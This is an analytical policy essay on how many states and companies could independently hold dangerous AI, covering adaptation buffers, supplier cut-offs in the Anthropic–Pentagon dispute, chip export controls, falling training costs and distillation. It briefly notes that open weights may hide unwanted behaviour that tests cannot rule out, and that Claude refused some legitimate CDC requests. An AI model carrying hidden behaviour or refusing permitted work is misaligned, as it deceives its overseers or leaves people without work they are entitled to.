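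Mass destruction by a small group has a fixed threshold. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the American power grid or to engineer smallpox in a garage. A population's immunity to smallpox does not improve when a company releases a better model, so an actor who reaches that capability years after the leader can still do as much harm as the leader could have done. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

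Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even here, because whoever has the best model can use it to defend against weaker ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. The argument is most convincing for software, where the owner of a better model can use it to find and fix a flaw before attackers with weaker models notice it. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it applies to biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. So the threshold is probably closer to relative for cyber attacks and closer to absolute for biological attacks.

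Disarming a nuclear power falls between these cases. Missile submarines stay in service for decades, so the sensor capability an attacker needs to find them is close to fixed over a few years. Over ten or twenty years, the target can add countermeasures that raise the requirement.

### Defenders who adapt

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model showing a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. During this time defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They could help power grid and water system operators rebuild their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or build the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise treat adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do.

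As defenders adapt, later actors have to reach a higher level of capability. If defenders take ten months to close the weakness that a new capability exploits, the actors with lags of 0, 2 and 6 months can use it for a while, and the other three arrive too late. Only actors whose lag is shorter than the time defenders need ever hold the capability, so if defenders needed 20 months, five would hold it. Some defences improve gradually instead, so the required level also rises gradually. The table counts the same six actors under each assumption, starting from the day the leader reaches the level.

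| What counts as holding the capability | Day 0 | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a fixed level | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Reaching a level that rises half as fast as the frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Reaching a fixed level before defenders close the weakness at 10 months | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Being within six months of the frontier | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

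A delay matters only if it pushes an actor's arrival past month ten. Slowing the actor with the six-month lag by five months would therefore take it off the list, but slowing the actor with the 30-month lag would change nothing, because it already arrives too late. Toner supports limited delays, such as keeping the best models private for a time, along with better forecasting so that defenders can start earlier. She opposes trying to stop the spread permanently, which she thinks would fail and would need very intrusive surveillance.

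The buffer can fail if AI advances so quickly that several threats arrive together, or if operators of old infrastructure take longer to adapt than attackers take to catch up. A new technique could also eliminate the buffer by making models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner does not extend her argument to contests over the frontier itself or to AI systems that escape human control.

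The buffer already looks short for cyber attacks, where open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Claude Fable 5 came out. That is mildly reassuring, but the September poll came only about three months after the launch, before open-weight models of similar skill were due. It also surveyed the public, who might not know about a break-in at a power company or a military network.

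## When a state that uses a supplier's AI counts as an independent holder

The six actors in the earlier example kept a capability once they reached it, but a state that reaches it with a supplier's model could lose it, most likely when it goes to war against the supplier's wishes.

A state that uses a supplier's AI counts as an independent holder if it could keep using that AI, at the same quality, in a war that the supplier or the supplier's government opposed. Allies do fight such wars. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt against American wishes, and they withdrew largely because the United States put pressure on the pound. A government planning a similar attack today would need to know whether the models it uses for intelligence analysis and cyber defence would still work the day after the attack, and whether they would still be good enough a year later.

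### What a supplier can take back

A state that rents a model over the internet could fail the test within hours, as the US government's June order against Mythos and Fable showed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's other models stayed available, so customers still had weaker ones to use. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using and warned that it probably wouldn't be the last.

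A state is much more independent of its AI supplier if the model runs on machines the state controls. The best evidence comes from the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut that evidence. According to the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a copy of Claude on the department's systems stays the same after installation. Anthropic cannot open it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what the department's staff type into it. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one with it.

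Terms of use are an even weaker restraint. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company had no technical means of enforcing the two bans that started the dispute. A government willing to go to war despite its supplier's objections would probably not be deterred by having to breach a contract.

Refusals that a developer builds into the model are harder to ignore. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A state can try to train such refusals out of an open-weight model, but not out of a sealed copy of a closed one.

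The two courts ruled differently because they applied different statutes. The California judge applied a law about sabotage by an "adversary" and found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law, under which the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that, on this reasoning, the ability to cut off a customer for not paying could be enough to make a supplier a risk. The dissenting judge objected that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked.

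The majority's reading is about right as a test of independence, though it may well be too broad as contract law. A state preparing for war has to consider what its supplier could do, whatever the supplier's motives are now. If a European or Asian government applied the same standard, every American AI company would count as a supply-chain risk.

An installed model keeps its abilities but falls behind as rivals' models improve. Suppose a state's best model is seven months behind the frontier when its suppliers stop providing new ones. A year later it is 19 months behind. If a tenth of the state's chips fail each year and it cannot replace them, it still has 90 percent of its computing power at that point. On these assumptions, losing updates hurts the state sooner than losing chips, at least against an opponent with current AI. But where the required capability is fixed, as it roughly is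 for help with making a biological weapon, the old model remains just as useful.

Having the chips on its own soil helps a state only if it also controls the people who run them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI governance initiative, warns that a foreign operator could cut off access, plant vulnerabilities or interfere with a model's behaviour. The state may also need help from the supplier's engineers. When the Pentagon began to remove Claude, Anthropic's chief executive offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) to provide the company's models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. A supplier that opposed its customer's war would not make that offer.

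### Rationing the most capable models

A state can also be denied access to a supplier's AI without any dispute. When Anthropic released Mythos on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia (listed in Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*, 2026), because it thought the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for public release. Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected.

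Access to Mythos was limited for security reasons and to conserve computing power. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access* summarises a Nikkei report of worries that more users would leave too little computing power for the US government to use Mythos effectively. Organisations in Japan, a close American ally, were among those waiting for access. The claim comes from an unnamed source, but the motive is plausible, and it would be much stronger if the United States were at war.

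Washington lifted the June controls at the end of that month, but the Commerce Department can impose them again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. By then, Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, but it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Government concerns had also forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

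The Commission's fallback shows the limits of having a second supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. That protected the Pentagon, since no single company could hold it up for long. An ally that buys from the same vendors has the same protection against any one company's refusal, but not against an order from Washington that covers all of them.

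### Whether a company and its government are one actor

Low estimates depend heavily on whether the forecaster counts American companies separately. The United States has at least three companies at or near the frontier, so forecasters who agree on the facts may arrive at two holders if they count governments and four or more if they count companies.

The Pentagon dispute is the best case for counting a state and its supplier separately. In January Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk, or might obtain the model without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The California judge pointed out that the two threats contradict each other,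 since invoking the act would have treated the company as essential to national security, not a danger to it. Anthropic refused and Hegseth excluded it, so the government did not get the model on the terms it wanted.

But a company that can refuse to supply a capability should count separately only if it could also use its AI for its own ends while its government tried to stop it. Anthropic has shown only that it can refuse some military uses, with considerable harm to itself. It complied with the June order within hours, which suggests that a company trying to fight its own war from commercial data centres would soon be stopped.

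The government also needed Anthropic and kept looking for ways to use its models. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal exclusion letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, was reportedly deploying Mythos, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the exclusion. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, expects such mutual dependence between technology companies and armed forces to grow.

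For a war between major powers, then, the United States and its AI companies are one holder, though an awkward one to run. The same goes for China, where the Communist Party has fewer legal obstacles to getting its way. There are two cases in which this could be wrong:

- A government can only commandeer what it knows about. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it. A company that kept a much stronger model secret would hold it alone for a while, which might be long enough for a cyber attack.
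- A company's staff may not cooperate. The government could seize the weights in a day, but it would still need people who knew how to run and improve the model.

### National programmes and the chips they run on

Abecassis and colleagues compare the ways a state without a frontier developer can get AI. The table below adapts their comparison to the test of independence.

| Arrangement | Who could interfere | The morning after a cut-off | A year later |
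|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a closed US model through the cloud | Developer, cloud company, Washington | Access gone, except to models the order spares | No access |
| Running a sealed copy of a closed US model at home | Developer and Washington, by withholding new versions | Works, with its built-in refusals | A year out of date |
| Running an open-weight model on US chips at home | Washington, by withholding chips; the publisher, by ending releases | Works | Works, but may be out of date, on fewer chips |
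| Relying on a national developer | Washington, by withholding chips | Works | Still improving, probably more slowly |

Mistral, a French company, is the usual example of a national developer. Abecassis and colleagues credit it and China's DeepSeek with coming fairly close to the frontier while spending less. If France fought a war that the United States opposed, Mistral's engineers would still be in France and under French law, so France passes the test on weights, updates and engineers. It does less well on capability, because a French model that trails the leaders by a year could be enough against a regional opponent but inadequate against the United States or China. Mistral also trains on Nvidia chips, like nearly all developers.

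The United States has far more AI chips than the rest of the G7. Abecassis and colleagues use Epoch AI's records of large computing clusters, measured in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. In October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 of these units, and the other six G7 members together had 79,000. Europe is building more. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, France's Alice Recoque was due in 2026, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If all five open on time, they will hold about half a million chips, many of them better than the H100. That is fewer than half the number of units the United States had in 2025, and American companies have kept building since.

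Programmes outside Europe depend on the same supplier. These figures date from 2025, and some were still plans:

- **South Korea:** Nvidia announced that it would supply the government and the largest companies with more than 260,000 chips.
- **India:** The government put about 38,000 chips into a subsidised pool for start-ups and researchers.
- **Japan:** The main public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has about 6,000 chips, and private companies own many more.
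- **The Gulf:** Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain ordered an initial 18,000 chips. The Emirati company G42 began building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

The Abu Dhabi site will be among the largest outside the United States and China, but under the announced plan OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The United Arab Emirates has far more hardware on its territory than Japan's public programme, yet it could be less independent, because American companies would be running the machines if the US government objected to their use. Japan's six thousand chips would keep working under Japanese control, though that is a small number for fighting a war.

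### Dependency, weakness and the proposed ways out

Abecassis and colleagues think states without frontier AI face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government can copy their data, withhold the best models or threaten to cut them off. If they hold back to avoid this, states with frontier AI may pull ahead of them in productivity, science and military operations. The events of 2026 support the claim about dependency, which the memo made seven months before the June order. The claim about weakness depends on how much a lag matters, which varies a great deal by the kind of war.

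Open-weight models are the cheaper way to avoid depending on a supplier. Abecassis and colleagues raise several objections to them. One is that licences restrict use, as with Meta's licence for its Llama models, which prohibits most military applications. This matters to a defence ministry in peacetime, but it would not stop a state at war from running a copy it already had. Another is that open models trail closed ones. The most serious is that governments will press developers to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough. A state could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind each month. A state that relies on open weights is therefore independent in a short war, but in a longer one only if someone abroad keeps publishing them.

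The publisher may also have hidden unwanted behaviour in the weights. A state can test for this, as the Pentagon does with each Claude model before approving it, but tests cannot rule it out. The US government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

Chatham House is more optimistic about smaller countries. It argues that high defence spending and the wish for sovereignty could make AI multipolar, and that if investors lose patience with expensive frontier models, attention could shift to cheaper open ones that are "good enough". It calls these conclusions speculative, and its paper does not assess the systems' usefulness on a battlefield. The paper is therefore evidence that more countries may have AI industries, but not that more countries could defeat a major power.

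Abecassis and colleagues prefer that middle powers pool computing power, researchers and data to build a frontier model. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about half a billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. The European Union alone has committed over 20 billion euros to AI facilities, so on these figures a pool could afford to build a frontier model. But Abecassis and colleagues caution that the projections are unreliable, and one forecaster they cite expects clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. At that price, the pool would probably fall behind as well.

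Their evidence on talent is weaker than it first looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have left for American companies, and it does not measure how many would go back. The plan also assumes that the United States keeps selling advanced chips to the pool. Members would control the weights, the updates and the terms of use, but in a long dispute with Washington they would have trouble replacing their hardware.

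The number of independent holders in a pool also depends on who controls the model. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether each country gets a copy or a central body runs the model for everyone. If ten members each hold the weights and have enough chips at home, the project could create ten independent holders. If a central body runs the model, there is at most one, and the others could cut off a member that goes to war without their approval.

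## Training a model: falling costs and controls on chips

Middle powers that pooled their resources to match the leaders would face higher training costs every year, but a state that only wanted to match last year's best model would pay less the longer it waited. Forecasters who consider only the rising cost will expect few actors to train a militarily decisive model, while those who consider only the falling cost will expect dozens.

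The largest training runs keep getting more expensive because developers add compute faster than chips get cheaper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, spending has to grow about 2.9-fold a year to keep up. Abecassis and colleagues use a projection for the most expensive run that implies growth in spending of about 2.4-fold a year. At either rate, an actor whose budget stays the same soon falls far behind.

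The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability has fallen. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to label 93 percent of a standard set of images correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Some recent models have roughly matched earlier ones with far less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored 148 with about an eleventh of the compute. It also slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute. Epoch AI calls the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points.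 Moonshot may also have trained on the outputs of stronger models, which would have reduced the compute it needed by drawing on compute that other developers had already used.

### How fast the cost of a fixed level falls

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability "algorithmic progress", although some of it comes from better training data. The best-known estimate, from 2024, is that this compute fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute alone adds, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training method. Frontier models had improved by more than their extra compute could explain, and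 the remainder was equivalent to about a sixfold reduction in the compute needed each year.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on which models are used to estimate it. The estimate is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50, and they do not know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies ways to restrain AI development. For each score on a benchmark index, the post draws a line through the models that successively reached that score with less compute than any before. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The individual lines run from twofold to 30,000-fold, so a few odd models can shift the average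 a lot. The post forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. The threefold and sixfold figures measure how fast the leaders' methods improve. MIRI measured catch-up, or how cheaply anyone can repeat what the leaders have done. Catch-up should be faster, since followers know the goal is reachable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on a better model's outputs. MIRI also counted gains from post-training, which the threefold figure leaves out. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress if later developers train with the benchmark in mind.

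In the comments on the full post, one critic argued that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 had driven the result because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both models, the average was 44-fold and the median remained 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable. Yet when asked for a prediction, the critic expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall nearly 13-fold in a year, so by the end neither was defending threefold as a rate of catch-up.

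Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a rate of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. It also notes that some improvements help more at larger scale, so these rates may not hold for small budgets. In experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a follower with a small budget gains less from new methods than the leader does. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates the results to 10^23.

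The catch-up rate is the right one to use when counting actors. About 6- to 16-fold a year seems reasonable for a follower that can read published methods and learn from stronger models, while threefold is a safer assumption for a follower that cannot.

### What a billion-dollar run costs later

The cost of repeating a training run can be written as a formula:

cost after *t* years = today's cost ÷ (algorithmic gain × hardware gain)^*t*

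Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the combined gain is 4.2-fold a year, or 17.6-fold over two years, and the same run would then cost about $57 million. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the combined gain is 8.4-fold a year, or 70.6-fold over two years, and the run would cost about $14 million.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the run costs $10 million |
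|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $238 million | $57 million | 38 months |
| 6× | $119 million | $14 million | 26 months |
| 16× | $45 million | $2 million | 18 months |
| 60× | $12 million | $0.1 million | 12 months |

All the inputs are assumptions. The billion dollars is a round number. The hardware gain comes from Pilz and colleagues' finding that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 1.3-fold gain per year instead, which would raise the $57 million to $66 million. The algorithmic rate affects the result far more. In the bottom row, a frontier model costs about as much as a luxury car, which probably shows only that nobody should extend a 60-fold rate for two years.

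The formula also covers only the final run. A developer has to hire some of the few people who know how to train a model, get the data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions, and pay for experiments that fail. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, and roughly half of it went to research and training in 2025. That half could have handled many runs the size of GPT-4's at once, which suggests that the final run is a small part of the research bill. A follower can skip some of the failed experiments, but not all.

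Running the model also takes chips, and for military use it may cost more than training. The formula assumes that the chips are for sale, but many of the actors in question cannot buy them.

### Who has the computing power

Most advanced AI chips come from a short chain of companies. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Google designs its own. The United States has legal power over Nvidia and strong influence over TSMC, which gives it a way to decide who gets the chips.

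American companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100 chips, which implies a world total equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, or 14 percent of that total. One author added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing. A colleague worked backwards from how much computing China's AI services seem to need and got 2.8 million. They did not share their numbers until both had finished, though the second author warns that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Some of the rented chips in the first tally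 are also counted in American totals.

Estimates by location are similar for the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates that the country had 67 percent of the world's AI data-centre power in 2024 and would have 73 percent in 2030 if companies build what they have announced. China's share in 2030 would be 5 percent and Britain's 3 percent. The Chinese figure is probably too low because it is based on public announcements.

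Estimates for countries other than the United States and China differ widely. On those announced plans, these countries together would have less than 11 gigawatts in 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe alone at about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031, assuming that developers complete most of the projects they have announced, publicly or privately. If the higher forecast is right, Europe would have enough computing capacity to train many models.

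### What the controls cover

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia's two newest families, Blackwell and Rubin, remain banned there. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an older chip that is still good enough to train advanced models, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included a 25 percent tariff, testing in the United States, and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

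Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but the Chinese government restricted imports to push companies towards domestic chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so letting them all in could raise China's total by roughly a fifth. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips, without giving a reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China.

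Chinese companies could also rent American AI chips, since American rules barred them from buying the chips but did not clearly bar them from using the chips remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China* cites a TechCrunch report that leading Chinese labs had used banned Blackwell chips remotely. Nobody has a good figure for the total computing power rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end would be a modest supplement to the computing power China owns, and the high end would be several times what it owns.

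A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other countries. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres and can cover chips already installed if the owner later takes on such a customer. Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, is exempt.

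The rule also affects countries that are not America's opponents. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, unless the chips are going to American companies. The United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for approved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). At the same time, BIS formally removed the January 2025 controls on model weights, which it had never enforced. American policy now tries to limit who has chips and leaves model weights mostly unrestricted.

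The new rule does least to stop smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power at the time. Trade records are consistent with smuggling, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

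China's own production is harder to estimate. Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year, nearly all for Chinese customers. Even if each had matched an H100, that would be about 1 percent of the world's present total. Output has probably grown since, and Kessler had a reason to choose a low number because he was defending the controls, but a gap of that size will take years to close.

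### Whether controls keep the number of actors low

Supporters of chip controls argue that an actor without chips cannot use cheaper training methods. Critics reply that controls only delay training and push China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American permission.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the best American labs have about sixteen times the computing power of the Chinese ones. If that ratio stays constant while the leaders' computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the Chinese labs would be 13 months behind by this formula at threefold algorithmic progress. They would be nine months behind at tenfold and six at 60-fold. Epoch AI estimates the actual lag at about seven months, and ChinaTalk adjusts that to nine, so the formula fits reasonably well if catch-up is fast. For open-weight models, Epoch AI found an average lag of only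 four months in the first part of 2026, shorter than even the 60-fold rate would give. Chinese labs have probably had help from renting American chips or learning from American models.

On the same assumptions, halving the Chinese labs' computing power again would add two or three months to their lag. If nobody had smuggled chips, and the labs had a third less computing power as a result, they would be a little over a month further behind. Those months could matter in a war between close rivals or to defenders fixing their software. But they do not remove China from any count of actors above a fixed level of capability, and they would remove it from a relative count only if the cutoff were very close to China's current position.

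Some evidence supports the reply about domestic industry. After the 2022 bans, Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips, and American officials eventually concluded that selling some H200s could slow that effort, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But when the chips became available, the Chinese government turned most of them away. This suggests that it now wants its own industry whether or not Washington sells to it, so relaxing the controls would not bring back the old dependence. The refusal does not show whether China would have made the same choice without the bans.

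Controls still hinder China somewhat in the meantime. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites Chinese analysts who think tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing, but who also expect demand for affordable AI services in China to speed up the move to domestic chips. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with strong reason to play down the effect of American policy, so the analysts' admission about access is more believable than their prediction about domestic chips.

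Controls probably do more to limit the number of actors outside China. Brazil or Indonesia could not easily replace Nvidia's chips, and Huawei has few to spare for export. A licence requirement lets Washington stop such a state from building up computing power, or ask for something in return. This could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories produce enough chips to sell abroad, since states that Washington had refused could buy them from China. More actors could then train their own models, though many would depend on China instead of the United States.

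The controls weaken over time for small actors because training a model of a given capability takes less and less computing. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that, 750 of them would take a little over five months to do the 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong Chinese model from December 2025. A company could therefore stay just under the limit in the new rule and still train a similar model. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the same chips running for five months in late 2028 could produce a model that would take about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, more than twice the estimate for GPT-5.

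BIS could lower the limit, but then data centres would have to check many more ordinary customers. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects regulators to have to keep lowering it as methods improve. It warns that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

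## Distillation and open-weight releases

Distillation, or training on the answers of another developer's stronger model, lets a developer that cannot buy enough chips train with less computing power. An actor that cannot train a model can download an open-weight one. A single open release can give dozens of actors access on the same day, whereas distillation adds them one at a time.

### How distillation works

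To distill a model, a developer writes a large number of questions and tasks, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and stores the answers. It discards answers that fail a check, such as code that does not pass its tests, and trains its own model (the student) to predict the rest word by word, much as pre-training does with internet text. The answers are better training material than most internet text, and the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error behind them. Strictly, distillation means teaching the student the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Companies rarely show customers those probabilities, so people now use the term for training on written answers too.

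A student model needs fairly little of its teacher's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The student's size matters more. R1 scored 80 percent on a hard American high-school mathematics exam. A student with 32 billion active weights, slightly fewer than R1 uses, scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent.

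American companies and officials think Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. In June researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, a model from China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

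Anthropic's accusation carries more weight than Graphistry's because Anthropic can see its own customers' traffic, while Graphistry's came from people who had tested the finished model. On Kratsios's account, Moonshot had little time to use Fable, because Fable came out in June, Washington's order kept it off the market until July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. If Moonshot used Fable at all, it probably did so only in the last stage of training.

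### Why it helps followers and not leaders

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asks whether companies that spend so much less on compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Better methods seem unlikely to be enough, because the leaders can pay the best researchers and run more experiments. Copying can work quickly, and academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, within seven months. But the leaders can copy too, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

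Distillation favours the follower, but Epoch AI's evidence for how much is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so distillation cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, though not tenfold, across a broad range of skills, and by much more for a narrow skill.

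By a rough calculation using the formula applied earlier to chip controls, a lab with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute is about 13 months behind if algorithms improve threefold a year. If distillation cuts the compute the lab needs to a third, the lag falls to eight months, and if it cuts it to a fifth, to just under six. Epoch AI's measured Chinese lag of about seven months lies between these two figures, though smuggled and rented chips could account for some of the reduction from 13 months.

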